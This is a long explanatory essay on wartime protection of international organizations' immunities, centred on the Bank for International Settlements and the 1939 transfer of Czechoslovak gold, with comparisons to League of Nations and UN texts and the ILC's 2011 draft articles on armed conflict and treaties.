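# International organizations' immunities under wartime and great-power pressure

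## What immunities do international organizations have, and do they cover war?

International organizations are bodies that states set up by treaty to do work they would not trust any one state to do alone, such as inspecting nuclear plants or settling payments between central banks. Most of them hold immunities, which legally bar courts and officials from acting against the organization, its property or its staff. Governments usually write these promises in peacetime and leave open what happens in a war, but the founders of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel (the Bank, or BIS) addressed war explicitly. They set up the Bank in 1930, mainly to handle the reparations that Germany owed from the First World War. Article 10 of the *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) made the Bank's property immune from seizure "in time of peace and in time of war".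 By the end of 1941, the six governments that had secured this promise from Switzerland were all in the Second World War, on opposite sides. How far did the promise hold, how have similar promises fared since, and what does the record imply for an international body that would itself develop advanced AI?

### Why states grant immunities

An international organization has no territory of its own. Its offices, accounts and staff are always inside some state, usually the host state, where it has its seat. If the host could use its police, courts and tax authorities to search the organization's files or tax its budget, it could pressure the organization to follow the host's policies or take money that other members had contributed.

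The International Court of Justice (2025), the main court of the United Nations, explained the basis of UN immunity in an advisory opinion on Israel's duties toward UN bodies in the occupied Palestinian territory. States owe one another immunity because they are sovereign equals, whereas the UN has immunity because it could not work independently without it. The judges cited the records of the 1945 San Francisco conference, whose drafters wanted to prevent any member from obstructing the UN's work or making it more costly. Lawyers call this kind of immunity functional, and it attaches to an official's job rather than to the person. The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, must waive an official's immunity where it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

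The constituent treaty, which creates the organization, usually promises immunities in a short general clause. A headquarters agreement with the host state, or a separate convention among the members, then fills in the detail.

### What the protection consists of

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) is such a convention, and it distinguishes several protections that are easy to confuse.

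Immunity from courts means nobody can sue the organization unless it agrees. Section 2 lets the UN waive this immunity in a particular case, but even then a winning creditor cannot enforce the judgment against UN property.

Immunity from lawsuits does not stop a ministry from requisitioning a warehouse or a parliament from passing a confiscation law, because neither needs a court to act. Section 3 therefore protects UN property from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation, whichever branch of government orders them. The protection applies "wherever located and by whomsoever held", so it covers UN money in a commercial bank. Section 5 adds the right to hold gold and to move funds across borders free of financial controls. These clauses matter considerably more in a war than immunity from lawsuits does, because governments then take property by decree.

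Inviolability bars officials from entering an organization's premises or opening its archives without its consent. It is separate from protection against confiscation because a government can do serious damage without taking anything. For example, an agent who photographs a file violates the archive even if he puts the file back.

Staff have their own, limited protection. Ordinary UN officials are immune from legal process for what they say and do in their official capacity, but not for their private conduct. Only the Secretary-General and the Assistant Secretaries-General receive the full immunities of diplomats. Officials are also exempt from national service, so a government at war cannot conscript them. Article 100 of the Charter of the United Nations (1945) adds a safeguard by forbidding staff to take instructions from any government, and its second paragraph commits member states not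 to try to influence them.

### Which texts cover war

Article 7 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, in force from January 1920, is the oldest and least detailed of the four main texts. It gave League officials diplomatic immunities "when engaged on the business of the League" and made the buildings and other property that the League occupied inviolable. Article 7 does not mention lawsuits, bank accounts or war, although the Covenant's main purpose was to prevent war.

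The Bank's founders had war in mind from the start. Two months before the final treaties, *International Bank* (1929), a report in New Zealand's *Dominion* newspaper, described a bank immune from control or confiscation "in peace time and war time". The final Article 10 protects the Bank's own assets and everything that others deposit with it from expropriation, requisition, seizure, confiscation, limits on moving gold or currency, and "any other similar measures".

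A Swiss charter could do little for assets outside Switzerland, and the Bank, which had no vault in Basel, kept its gold with central banks elsewhere. The Brussels Protocol of 30 July 1936 addressed this problem. The Swiss official text, the *Protokoll über die Immunitäten der Bank für Internationalen Zahlungsausgleich* (1936), lists Belgium, Britain, Canada, Australia, India, France, Greece, Italy and Japan among the contracting governments. The contracting governments confirmed for their own territories the immunity in peace and war that the Hague settlement of 1930 had given the Bank, and they applied it to property that other institutions held for the Bank.

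The Bank's charter has strong wording on war, but it protects a narrow range of things. It has no article on lawsuits, premises or archives, and it gives employees only some tax relief. The headquarters agreement now printed in BIS's *Textes fondamentaux* (2019) dates only from 1987.

By contrast, the UN texts grant broad protection and do not mention war. Article 105 of the Charter grants "such privileges and immunities as are necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes", and the 1946 Convention spells these out. The closest the Convention comes to mentioning war is a promise that staff and their families will get the same help as diplomats in returning home "in time of international crisis".

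| Text | War named? | What it protects | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations Covenant, Article 7 | No | Officials on League business; buildings and property the League occupied | League members, until they left |
| BIS charter, Article 10, with the 1936 Protocol | Yes | Assets, deposits, movement of gold and currency | Switzerland; the Protocol's parties |
| United Nations Charter, Article 105 | No | Whatever the UN's purposes make "necessary" | All UN members |
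| United Nations Convention of 1946 | No | Property, funds, premises, archives, staff; bars lawsuits | States that have acceded |

Article 105 and the 1946 Convention do not mention war, but the International Court of Justice has held that they "do not cease to operate in the context of armed conflict", and it applied this to UN premises and property in particular. The Court reasoned that the UN often works where people are fighting, so an immunity that ended when fighting began would defeat its own purpose. This reasoning is persuasive, but it took eighty years to arrive and rests on the UN's particular mission. An organization that works in laboratories or bank vaults could not simply borrow it. Drafters of a new treaty who want wartime protection would do better to state it explicitly, as the Bank's founders did.

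### Whom the promise binds

A treaty binds the states that accept it. That sounds too obvious to need stating, yet it decides several of the wartime cases.

The Bank's charter is a grant under the law of Switzerland, its host, and a state can normally take back what it grants. So the six governments made Switzerland sign a separate *Convention respecting the Bank for International Settlements* (1930), in which it promised not to repeal or amend the charter without their agreement. The promise initially ran for fifteen years, but in June 1930 the parties extended it to the whole life of the Bank.

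The 1930 convention imposed duties on Switzerland alone, so the Bank's position in London or Paris depended on the Hague settlement and the 1936 Protocol. Britain had signed both before it became a belligerent, so its treatment of the Bank during the war is a fair test of whether a signatory would honor them in wartime.

These treaties did not bind countries outside them, the most important of which was the United States. The American participant in founding the Bank was a private banking group that included J. P. Morgan, and the US government stayed out of the agreements. The Bank still shipped about 130 tonnes of gold to New York between October 1938 and June 1940 on behalf of European central banks, according to BIS's *Introductory Note on the Bank for International Settlements 1930–1945* (1997). The gold was much safer from the German army there, but it was no longer covered by the treaties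 that promised immunity.

The League's difficulty was that its members could leave on two years' notice. The membership list in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* shows that Japan left in March 1935, Germany in October 1935 and Italy in December 1939. The United States had never joined, and its 1921 peace treaty with Germany stated that the Covenant did not bind the United States. In the view of the State Department's annotators, Germany's ratification of the Treaty of Versailles gave it duties under the Covenant toward all the other parties to that treaty, including those that never joined the League, and they owed Germany nothing in return. In 1940 nobody was in a position to enforce those duties.

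The UN has less trouble with states outside its treaties because nearly every state is a member, and 162 members are parties to the 1946 Convention. Article 105 of the UN Charter refers to immunities "in the territory of each of its Members", and the International Court of Justice has held that a state must also respect them in territory it occupies, because it controls that territory.

### How an organization can pursue a breach

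If Switzerland had blocked the Bank's accounts in 1940, Article 11 of the Bank's charter would have let the Bank take the Swiss government to an arbitration tribunal in its own name, without asking any state to bring the claim for it. The 1930 Hague Agreement, in the copy at the National Security Archive, gives that tribunal five members, appointed for five years, and makes its decisions final. Switzerland could have added a sixth member for the case, so the charter gives the president a casting vote in the event of a tie. Under the 1930 convention, any of the six governments could also have brought Switzerland before the same tribunal.

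This clause is strong on paper, but it depends on a working tribunal, which governments must appoint. According to BIS's *Hague Arbitral Tribunal*, the appointing governments today are those of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. By June 1940 Germany and Italy were at war with France and Britain, and it is hard to imagine the four of them maintaining a tribunal together. Article 11 also covers only disputes with Switzerland and provides no means of enforcing an award. The tribunal has proved useful in calmer times. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Arbitral Tribunal* records a public hearing in 2002 in a case brought by private shareholders, and the final award followed in September 2003.

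The UN cannot sue a member before the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to cases there. Instead, under Section 30 of the 1946 Convention, when the UN and a member disagree about the Convention, the UN asks the Court for an advisory opinion, which both sides must accept as "decisive". The League's Covenant had no such procedure for Article 7. Members could take disputes with each other over the treaty to arbitration or a court, and the Council could ask for an advisory opinion.

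Recent events show how slowly the UN's remedy works. In January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned Israel that he could refer it to the Court unless it repealed its laws against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and returned seized property (Nichols 2026, for Reuters). Israel's ambassador replied that the authorities were "not fazed", according to Arab News' *UN could take Israel to top court*. Israeli authorities then began demolishing UNRWA's Sheikh Jarrah compound in East Jerusalem. A United Nations statement called the compound inviolable. In August the UN protested against the seizure of another UNRWA facility in the city.

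### Four ways protection fails

Protection can fail in four ways, and a cure for one is often useless against another.

A government may break the rule by sending in police or bulldozers even though it has accepted the treaty and the treaty covers the case. This is how the UN sees Sheikh Jarrah. Better wording would not have helped there, because the treaty was already clear. The organization lacks a way to impose consequences for a breach or to put what it values out of the government's reach.

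Perhaps more often, a government claims an exception to the rule and maintains that it is still obeying the law. i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu justified the August seizure by citing UNRWA employees' involvement in terrorism and in the attack of 7 October 2023. Two participants in the 2025 proceedings had likewise told the Court that security concerns and doubts about UNRWA's neutrality could justify limits on immunity. The judges accepted that immunity must not shelter abuse, but they required states to pursue complaints through the agreed procedures rather than act on their own assessment.

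The law of armed conflict may provide another exception. It tolerates some incidental damage to civilian buildings, and it lets an attacker strike a protected building that the enemy is using for military purposes. Scholars disagree about whether these rules apply to UN premises such as schools, according to Kunyang Li's *The UN in the Line of Fire* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Some think the law of armed conflict prevails because it is the more specific body of law, while others treat UN immunity as absolute. Li sides with the second group and faults the Court for writing only that military damage "may" violate the Convention. The wording of an immunity clause does make a difference here. Article 105 protects what is "necessary", which a government can dispute. It is much harder to plead war as an exception to a clause that promises immunity in time of war. Some host states openly reserve an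 exception through a security clause in the headquarters agreement.

In other cases, the government was not bound by the treaty. Germany had left the League by 1940, and the United States had signed none of the Bank's treaties. Whatever such a government does with the organization's property, it does not breach the treaty, so the organization has no breach to take to a tribunal. It can only get the government to join the treaty or keep its assets and people out of that government's territory.

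Finally, a government may control the organization from inside. Immunity stops government officials from entering without consent, but the organization's leaders can give that consent. A state that fills the senior posts, or controls the decisive votes or the funding, can therefore have the organization hand over its files without violating its immunity. The immunity then helps that state by keeping courts and other members from investigating. Article 100 of the UN Charter is meant to prevent this kind of influence, but pressure on an official is far harder to prove than a raid on a building.

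## Does war end the treaties that create and host an organization?

An organization can complain of a breach only while the treaty that grants its immunity is in force. If the outbreak of war cancelled treaties between enemies, a belligerent could enter the organization's offices and take its money without breaking any promise. Lawyers once believed, roughly, that war did cancel them. Most now accept that the treaty creating an organization survives a war among its members. Whether the headquarters agreement also survives is less settled, and that agreement often contains a clause that lets the host protect its own security.

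### From cancellation to survival

In 1817 the British High Court of Admiralty called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations disappear with the first hostility. The US Supreme Court was more selective. It held in 1823 that war at most suspends a treaty that grants permanent rights and covers war as well as peace. In *Karnuth v. United States* (1929) it went further and said that promises about what states will do during a war stay in force, while treaties of friendship and alliance end. The following year, the Bank's founders wrote "in time of war" into its charter. On the reasoning in *Karnuth*, such a promise would stay in force and begin to apply when war broke out.

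An early attempt to write the rules down gave little protection to the treaties that create organizations. The Institut de Droit International's *Règlement concernant les effets de la guerre sur les traités* (1912), a resolution by a private association of international lawyers, started from the principle that treaties survive war, but it listed some that war ends automatically. The first on the list, ahead of alliances, were "pactes d'associations internationales" (pacts of international association). The phrase is vague and older than the League of Nations, but one could easily read it to include a treaty like the League's Covenant. Article 9 limited the effect by keeping collective agreements in force between each belligerent and the states outside the war. On that reading, a war between two members would have ended the treaty between those two but left each of them bound to the rest.

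The British and American governments took a similar position after the Second World War. In January 1948 the Foreign Office wrote that war only suspended technical, non-political treaties between enemies, and that peace revived them automatically. Its examples included the postal and telegraph conventions, under which some of the oldest international organizations work. It added that war would not suspend a convention designed for wartime, such as the Red Cross Convention. In a letter the same month, the State Department confirmed that the technical treaties had stayed in force between belligerents and neutrals.

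The Vienna Convention of 1969, the main treaty on the law of treaties, does not settle whether war ends a treaty. Under Article 73, nothing in the Convention prejudges a question that arises from the outbreak of hostilities between states. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, had decided in 1963 to leave war out of its draft, partly because it would have had to consider whether the use of force was legal. Diplomats at the Vienna conference then added Article 73 to make the omission explicit.

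In Helsinki in 1985, the same association of lawyers, the Institut de Droit International, reversed its position on organizations. Under Article 6 of its resolution *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, a war between members does not affect the treaty that created their organization. Like the 1912 text, the resolution carries scholarly authority but does not bind governments.

### The 2011 draft articles

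The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) is the fullest modern statement of the law on this question. Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not automatically terminate or suspend a treaty, either between enemies or between a belligerent and a state at peace. Lucius Caflisch, who steered the draft through its final stage, cautions in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* that Article 3 does not create an outright presumption that treaties continue, because such a presumption might have contradicted existing law. Article 3 therefore removes the old assumption that war ends treaties, but lawyers still have to examine each treaty.

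The International Law Commission's 2011 draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties set out steps for deciding whether a treaty survives a war. If the treaty has a provision on armed conflict, that provision applies (Article 4). Otherwise, the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation apply (Article 5). If interpretation gives no clear answer, the relevant factors under Article 6 include the treaty's subject, purpose and number of parties, and the scale, extent and duration of the conflict. A treaty with many parties outside the war has a better chance of surviving. Article 7 then refers to an annex of twelve kinds of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue, at least in part.

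The International Law Commission's annex includes "treaties which are constituent instruments of international organizations", so these treaties are presumed to survive war, though a government can try to rebut that presumption. The Commission reasoned that an organization has a legal personality separate from its members, so its founding treaty resembles one that creates a permanent regime, such as the permanent neutrality of a territory. It found "scant evidence of practice to the contrary" in modern times. Iran and Iraq, for example, kept sitting side by side in UN meetings while they fought each other in the 1980s.

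A lack of contrary practice is fairly weak support, and the Commission conceded that evidence of state practice in this area is hard to find. The conclusion is still convincing, because it would be unworkable for a treaty with a hundred parties to lapse each time two of them went to war.

A founding treaty can remain in force while the organization does nothing, because the organization's own rules still decide whether belligerents keep taking part, whether work stops and even whether the organization dissolves. The presumption covers an immunity clause inside the founding treaty, but the annex has no entry for separate conventions on immunities. Such a convention would have to qualify as a "law-making" treaty, another category in the annex, or pass the ordinary tests. The International Court of Justice settled the point for the UN's 1946 Convention in 2025, but other organizations have no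 such ruling.

Two further articles treat the defender and the aggressor differently. Under Article 14, a state acting in self-defence may suspend all or part of a treaty as far as the treaty is incompatible with its defence. It may not terminate the treaty or suspend provisions designed to apply in armed conflict. The Commission gives the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims as an example, and one could argue something similar for an immunity clause that mentions war. Article 15 bars an aggressor from ending or suspending a treaty where doing so would benefit it.

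The articles are not binding as a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them in 2011 and commended them to governments, according to the United Nations' *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*. In a United Nations note from the same year, Caflisch acknowledged that the first seven articles and the annex were the controversial part of the draft. Organizations would rely most on those provisions.

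### The headquarters agreement

The International Law Commission's draft articles on how armed conflict affects treaties don't cover headquarters agreements, because one of the parties is an organization. The Commission thought that including such agreements would complicate the draft for little benefit, since organizations "rarely if ever engage in armed conflict" on a scale that would affect their treaties. Where an organization is party to a treaty alongside states, the articles cover what the states owe each other but not what they owe the organization.

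The commentary does accept that some of the articles might apply by analogy. The analogy is good, because if war does not automatically cancel a treaty between two enemies, it should hardly cancel one between a host and an organization that is not fighting anyone. But a host could dispute this, and the organization would have to win the argument.

The 1986 Vienna Convention on treaties with international organizations does not settle the matter either. Its Article 74 leaves open questions arising from hostilities between states, as Article 73 of the 1969 Convention does. It also leaves open what happens to a treaty when the organization ceases to exist or a state gives up its membership. The 1986 Convention needs ratification by 35 states to enter into force, and states have been slow to ratify it.

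Because there is so little general law, the wording of each agreement matters more. The Conseil fédéral suisse (1987), Switzerland's government, promised in its headquarters agreement with the Bank that no Swiss official would enter the Bank's premises without the Bank's express consent. The agreement also makes the archives inviolable "à tout moment" (at any time), wherever they are. According to the Commission's commentary, the diplomats who drafted the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations added "at any time" to its clause on embassy archives to make clear that the protection continued in armed conflict. The Bank could argue that the phrase has the same effect in its own agreement, although the clause on its premises does not include it.

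Agreements also differ in how a host can withdraw from them. Either side can end the Bank's agreement on two years' notice. The UN's 1947 agreement with the United States ends if the UN's seat leaves the country, and only the UN can decide to move it (United Nations, 1947).

### Ways out that leave the treaty standing

A government rarely needs to end a treaty to escape an inconvenient part of it, because it can suspend that obligation while the treaty stays in force. Under Article 9 of the 2011 draft, a state that wants to suspend a treaty because of a war must notify the other parties. They may object, in which case the dispute stays open until the states settle it.

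A government can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, which Article 18 of the draft keeps available. Under the strict test in the 1969 Vienna Convention, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. War is hard to plead as such a change where the treaty mentions war, since the parties plainly foresaw it. A host has a somewhat better case if its agreement does not mention war.

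Necessity excuses a breach of a treaty but leaves the treaty in force. Under the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed. The state must comply again once the peril passes, and it may owe compensation. A state would have a good claim of necessity if its soldiers entered an organization's building without consent to put out a fire that threatened the neighbourhood, but not if its intelligence service copied the organization's files because they might prove useful.

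A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. It excuses only the breach of obligations owed to the wrongdoer. An invaded state may therefore be justified in withholding something it owes the invader, but not in seizing the property of an organization to which both belong. If the organization itself has broken the law, a separate set of articles that the Commission adopted in 2011 allows countermeasures against it within limits, including respect for the inviolability of its premises and archives.

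A security clause lets a host avoid most of these tests. Under Article 25 of the Bank's 1987 agreement, nothing in the agreement affects the Swiss government's right to take "toutes les précautions utiles dans l'intérêt de la sécurité de la Suisse" (all useful precautions in the interest of Switzerland's security). "Useful" is a low standard, but the government must contact the Bank as quickly as circumstances permit so that the two can agree on measures to protect the Bank's interests. The Bank can also take a dispute over the clause to arbitration. In a later agreement with the ICoC Association, which oversees private security companies, the Swiss Federal Council reserved the power to take all "necessary" measures, which sounds somewhat narrower.

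Article 25 qualifies only the 1987 agreement, not the 1930 charter, which protects the Bank's assets and deposits in peace and war. The Bank's gold and accounts therefore have firmer legal protection against a Swiss security measure than its building and files do.

The US Congress included its own reservation in Public Law 357, the resolution that authorized the president to bring the UN agreement into effect. Under Section 6, nothing in the agreement shall be construed as "in any way diminishing, abridging, or weakening" the US right "to safeguard its own security" or its right "completely to control the entrance of aliens" into US territory outside the headquarters district, its immediate vicinity and the routes needed to reach it.

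It is unclear whether the exception for the headquarters district limits the security right or only the control of entry. According to *It's Time to Curb U.N.-Based Spies*, a Heritage Foundation advocacy paper, the State Department concluded in a 1952 memorandum that the United States could deny foreigners access to the headquarters itself for security reasons. Read that broadly, the right would let the host override almost any promise in the agreement by citing its security. The UN has a reasonable answer, because Section 6 is in an American statute, not in the text that both sides signed, and the Secretary-General merely drew the General Assembly's attention to it. Congress also later acknowledged in the U.S. Code that the United States had accepted a duty to admit people on UN business.

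### A war among members, step by step

Suppose an organization has forty members, a laboratory in a neutral host state and a branch office in state B. Its founding treaty protects its property from seizure but does not mention war. Its headquarters agreement contains the Swiss security clause and can be ended on two years' notice. State A then invades B.

The founding treaty stays in force among all forty members. A and B still owe their contributions and must respect the organization's property, unless the organization's own rules suspend their participation. B may suspend particular duties that are incompatible with defending itself, such as a duty to admit A's officials to the branch office. B would find it much harder to justify seizing the branch's bank account, because it can defend itself without taking the money.

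An aggressor state may not suspend a treaty to its own advantage. But the International Law Commission made this rule depend largely on the UN Security Council identifying the aggressor, and until the Council does so, the state can argue its case under the ordinary rules. If the state has a veto, the Council will probably never make that decision. The rule is therefore weakest against the great powers, which are the members best able to threaten an organization.

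The host is at peace with both sides, so its headquarters agreement with the organization remains fully in force, including any right of A's and B's delegates to attend meetings. The draft articles also preserve the host's duties as a neutral, which it could cite if the laboratory began military work for one side.

Six months later the host enters the war to help defend B. The founding treaty still binds all three belligerents, and the other thirty-seven members' obligations do not change. The host may now suspend duties toward A that are incompatible with collective self-defence, such as letting A's delegates travel freely. The host is not at war with the organization, so by analogy the headquarters agreement survives too. Even if the host gave notice to end the agreement that day, it would remain bound for two more years.

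The host can, however, invoke the security clause without notice. It could use the clause to post guards at the laboratory and exclude staff who are citizens of A. It might also claim a right to search the building. The organization would reply that a search destroys the inviolability the agreement promises, but the clause's words "nothing in this agreement" cover that promise too. An arbitration tribunal might therefore ask only whether the search was a genuine precaution, probably long after it took place.

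When the fighting ends, the suspended duties should resume "as soon as possible", in the words of the Institut de Droit International. The host can then withdraw its guards and readmit excluded staff, but it cannot reverse the disclosure of any files it has copied.

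## Did governments respect the immunity of the Bank for International Settlements?

Britain respected the Bank's immunity in the spring of 1939, even though this let Germany take gold that belonged to occupied Czechoslovakia. In September, with Britain at war, the Treasury decided that the full immunity no longer bound it. The United States had made no promise of immunity to the Bank, and in 1941 it froze the Bank's American assets. Neither government confiscated the Bank's property, so whether the immunity failed depends partly on how different freezing property is from taking it.

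### The gold that Germany took

In early 1939 the National Bank of Czechoslovakia, the country's central bank, had about 50 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England in London. It had entrusted 23.1 tonnes of this to the Bank for International Settlements, which held it there in its own account. The other 27 tonnes or so were in the National Bank's name.

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March. According to *The Bank for International Settlements actually financed Hitler’s war machine* (2013), a popular account, soldiers went to the National Bank and ordered its directors, on pain of death, to send two transfer requests. One asked the BIS to move the 23.1 tonnes of gold to its account for the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, also at the Bank of England. The other asked the Bank of England to move the remaining 27 tonnes into the BIS's account. The evidence for the death threat is thin,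 but the BIS accepts in its own history that the order it received was given under duress, adding that this emerged only later.

The BIS checked the order and passed it to London. According to the Bank of England's internal history, the chief cashier received a request on 21 March to move gold worth about £5.6 million from the BIS's No. 2 account to its No. 17 account. Staff moved most of it that day and a small further amount on the 22nd. The BIS's *Note on gold operations involving the Bank for International Settlements* (1997) dates the transfer of the 1,845 bars to 22 March, which is probably when the operation finished. Both accounts were at the Bank of England, so a bookkeeping entry was enough to give Germany control of the gold.

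By 31 March the Reichsbank had disposed of all the gold. About £4 million worth went to the central banks of Belgium and the Netherlands, and it sold the rest in London. The Bank of England maintained that the ownership of the gold was not its concern. According to its history, however, officials were "fairly sure" at the time that the No. 2 account was Czechoslovak, and believed that the No. 17 account was the Reichsbank's.

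### The gold that Germany did not get

The British government moved quickly to protect the gold held in the National Bank's own name. On 16 March the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir John Simon, told Parliament that he had asked the Bank of England to make no exceptional transfers of Czechoslovak gold without consulting the government. His answer is in Hansard (1939), the official record of parliamentary debates. Within days, the UK Parliament passed the *Czecho-Slovakia (Restrictions on Banking Accounts) Act, 1939* (1939), which stopped banks from paying out of Czechoslovak accounts, or transferring gold from them, until the Treasury lifted the ban.

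The Act covered the 27 tonnes held in the National Bank's name, which a *Financial News* report from the end of May described as blocked. The US Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, kept the cutting in his *Diary, Book 199* (1939). The Act did not cover the 23.1 tonnes held through the Bank. According to Hansard, Simon told the Commons on 26 May that including them would have broken Britain's treaty obligations, because the Bank's immunity also protected property it held for others.

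| | Gold held through the Bank | Gold in the National Bank's name |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 23.1 tonnes | Almost 27 tonnes |
| Order from occupied Prague | Move it to the Reichsbank's account | Move it to the Bank's account |
| Britain's power to stop the order | None, according to its legal advisers | Full |
| Result | The Reichsbank had disposed of it by 31 March | Blocked in London |

Both holdings had the same owner and custodian, and both orders came from a bank under German control. The decisive difference was the name on the account. The founders had given the Bank immunity so that no government could take what depositors left with it. Here the depositor was under occupation, and the only government in a position to protect it could not act because of the immunity. If the second order had gone through, the same immunity would have covered the other 27 tonnes.

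Blocking the gold did not return it to the Czechoslovaks. The Treasury planned to use the blocked assets, which also included bank balances and securities, to repay British creditors and pay for refugee relief. According to a US Embassy despatch in Morgenthau's diary, Britain did not want to repeat the mistake it had made after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, when it released Austrian assets and then had to negotiate over Austria's debts without them. Britain had also paid deposits to Czech arms factories for guns and armour plate that it had not yet received.

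In *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*, Michalek puts Czechoslovakia's gold losses in 1939 and 1940 at more than 45 tonnes. After the war, the Allied commission that distributed recovered gold recognized Czechoslovakia's claim to a share, but American pressure delayed delivery until 1982.

### Did the treaties really tie Britain's hands?

Most members of Parliament learned of the transfer only in May, from the newspapers. Simon took advice from the Law Officers, the government's senior lawyers, and announced their conclusions on 5 June. He said the Protocols of 1930 and 1936 barred the government from stopping the transfer "by way of legislation or otherwise". The new Act did not apply to the Bank's gold, and even if it had, the Treasury would have breached the treaties by withholding consent to a transfer. The Bank of England had no right to refuse its customer's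 order, and the Treasury had no way to get a court ruling first (Hansard, 5 June).

The advice is hard to fault as a reading of the treaties. The contracting governments had promised not to restrict the movement of the BIS's gold, and ordering the Bank of England to keep it would have broken that promise. But the advice dealt only with what the British government could forbid. It did not show that the BIS had to obey the order from Prague, or that Britain could not ask the BIS to wait.

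The Bank's president, the Dutch banker Johan Beyen, defended the transfer as a technical matter. In an interview with a French financial paper, which British newspapers reported, he said that the Bank had only to check that the order was valid. Swiss law did not require it to ask whether Germany had put pressure on the National Bank. Brendan Bracken, a Conservative member of Parliament, had taken the opposite view in the Commons a few days earlier, on 26 May. He argued that no British banker would cash a cheque from a customer he knew to be under duress, and that the banker would ask for more details and try to delay. Bracken pointed out that London banks had refused the Reichsbank's requests for Austrian deposits after Germany annexed Austria.

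Bracken had the stronger argument. Beyen may have been right that Swiss law did not require him to investigate, but immunity from government interference did not prevent him from taking more time. He could have asked a Swiss court for guidance or waited for the next meeting of the Bank's board. German troops had been in Prague for less than a week, which was reason enough to suspect duress without an investigation.

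By 22 March the governor of the Bank of France had telephoned Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, who also sat on the board of the Bank for International Settlements. The French governor proposed that they urge their treasuries to protest jointly to Beyen, and that the two governors themselves ask Beyen to transfer no Czechoslovak assets before the next board meeting. Norman declined both proposals. He thought it "wrong and dangerous" for the future of the Bank for International Settlements if board members tried to influence its president for political reasons.

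The French government also approached the British government directly. Britain replied that it did not control the Bank's management and that the immunities ruled out any restriction on the gold (Hansard, 11 July). Simon later said that the Bank of England had been told of this exchange on 24 March (Hansard, 29 June). By then the gold was in the Reichsbank's account, although some of it may still have been in London.

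The treaties do not explain why Britain refused to protest, because a protest would not have restricted anything. The US Embassy thought that the immunity was genuine, but that Britain also did not want to irritate Germany by pressing the Bank to seek a ruling from the Swiss courts or an international court in The Hague. This is only a diplomat's judgment, but it fits the evidence. Britain had a good legal reason not to block the gold, but the law was also a convenient excuse to avoid awkward questions about it.

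On 5 June Harold Macmillan, a Conservative backbencher and later prime minister, asked whether Britain could take Switzerland to arbitration, before the tribunal provided for in the 1930 convention, for allowing the Bank to act as it did. He also asked whether the Bank of England could instead bring a case against the Bank for International Settlements. Simon, speaking from memory, answered that he knew of no dispute about whether the Bank for International Settlements had acted lawfully.

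This was a weak answer, since members had been disputing the point for two weeks. Macmillan's own case had problems too. Switzerland was an odd defendant, because it had kept its promise to leave the Bank alone. A ruling might have helped later depositors by settling whether the Bank could delay an order it had reason to think was forced. But it would have come too late for the Czechoslovaks, because the Reichsbank had emptied the account more than two months earlier.

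Parliament did not know that, and on 26 May members were still urging Simon to hold on to the gold. Simon said he did not know where it was and wrote to Norman the same day to ask. Norman replied, without answering the question, that the Bank of England held gold for the Bank for International Settlements from time to time and could not tell whose it was. Simon repeated this to the Commons as fact, although the Bank of England's officials had been fairly sure whose gold it was when they moved it.

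Norman also refused to wait for legal advice. On 1 June the BIS ordered sales and shipments of another £860,000 in gold, which the Reichsbank had sent to London. The Bank of England asked Simon about the order, and he wanted to consult the Law Officers. When the BIS complained that the delay would disrupt payments due the next day, the Bank of England carried out the order without the Law Officers' opinion. They later approved it.

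### How Britain changed its mind

In July 1939 Lord Strabolgi, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would still have felt bound to release the gold if Britain and Germany had been at war. He withdrew his motion without getting an answer, but the Treasury gave one within two months.

Around the outbreak of war, Sir Richard Hopkins, a senior Treasury official, told Norman that the government did not consider itself bound to observe the Bank's full immunities in wartime. On 4 September, the day after Britain declared war, Norman wrote to object that the decision was "quite at variance" with the usual interpretation. Britain had signed the Brussels Protocol in 1936 and ratified it in 1937 without expressing any doubt, and its Law Officers had upheld the immunities only that summer. He warned that neutral countries would be surprised and that enemy propagandists would accuse Britain of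 ignoring its agreements whenever that suited it. He added that the Bank of England would of course accept an official decision.

Norman received no direct reply. Instead, Hopkins sent him six instructions on the Chancellor's behalf:

1. The Bank of England should not act on an order from the Bank that seemed likely to benefit the enemy.
2. It should not act on any order without consulting the Treasury.
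3. The Treasury would approve an order only if satisfied that it was unlikely to benefit the enemy.
4. An order then pending would depend on what the Bank was prepared to say about ownership.
5. The Bank of England was to treat the hold on that order as a temporary stop during the investigation.
6. Britain would assure neutral countries that it would approve orders shown to be on their behalf, once the Treasury was satisfied about ownership.

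These instructions are difficult to reconcile with a promise that explicitly mentioned war. In June, Simon had told Parliament that the Treasury would breach the treaties if it withheld consent to a single transfer. Three months later, every transfer needed the Treasury's consent. The treaties had not changed, and the Bank of England's history contains no legal argument for the new position.

Britain could have cited Germany's breaches as a partial defence. Bracken had asked in May whether it mattered that Germany had torn up the agreements, and Strabolgi had argued that German breaches made the Bank's statutes void. Such breaches might have excused Britain from its duties to Germany, but Britain owed the same duties to Belgium, Greece and Italy, which were all neutral in September 1939. The sixth instruction partly met their interests, though it required them to prove ownership before they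 could use property that the treaty already protected.

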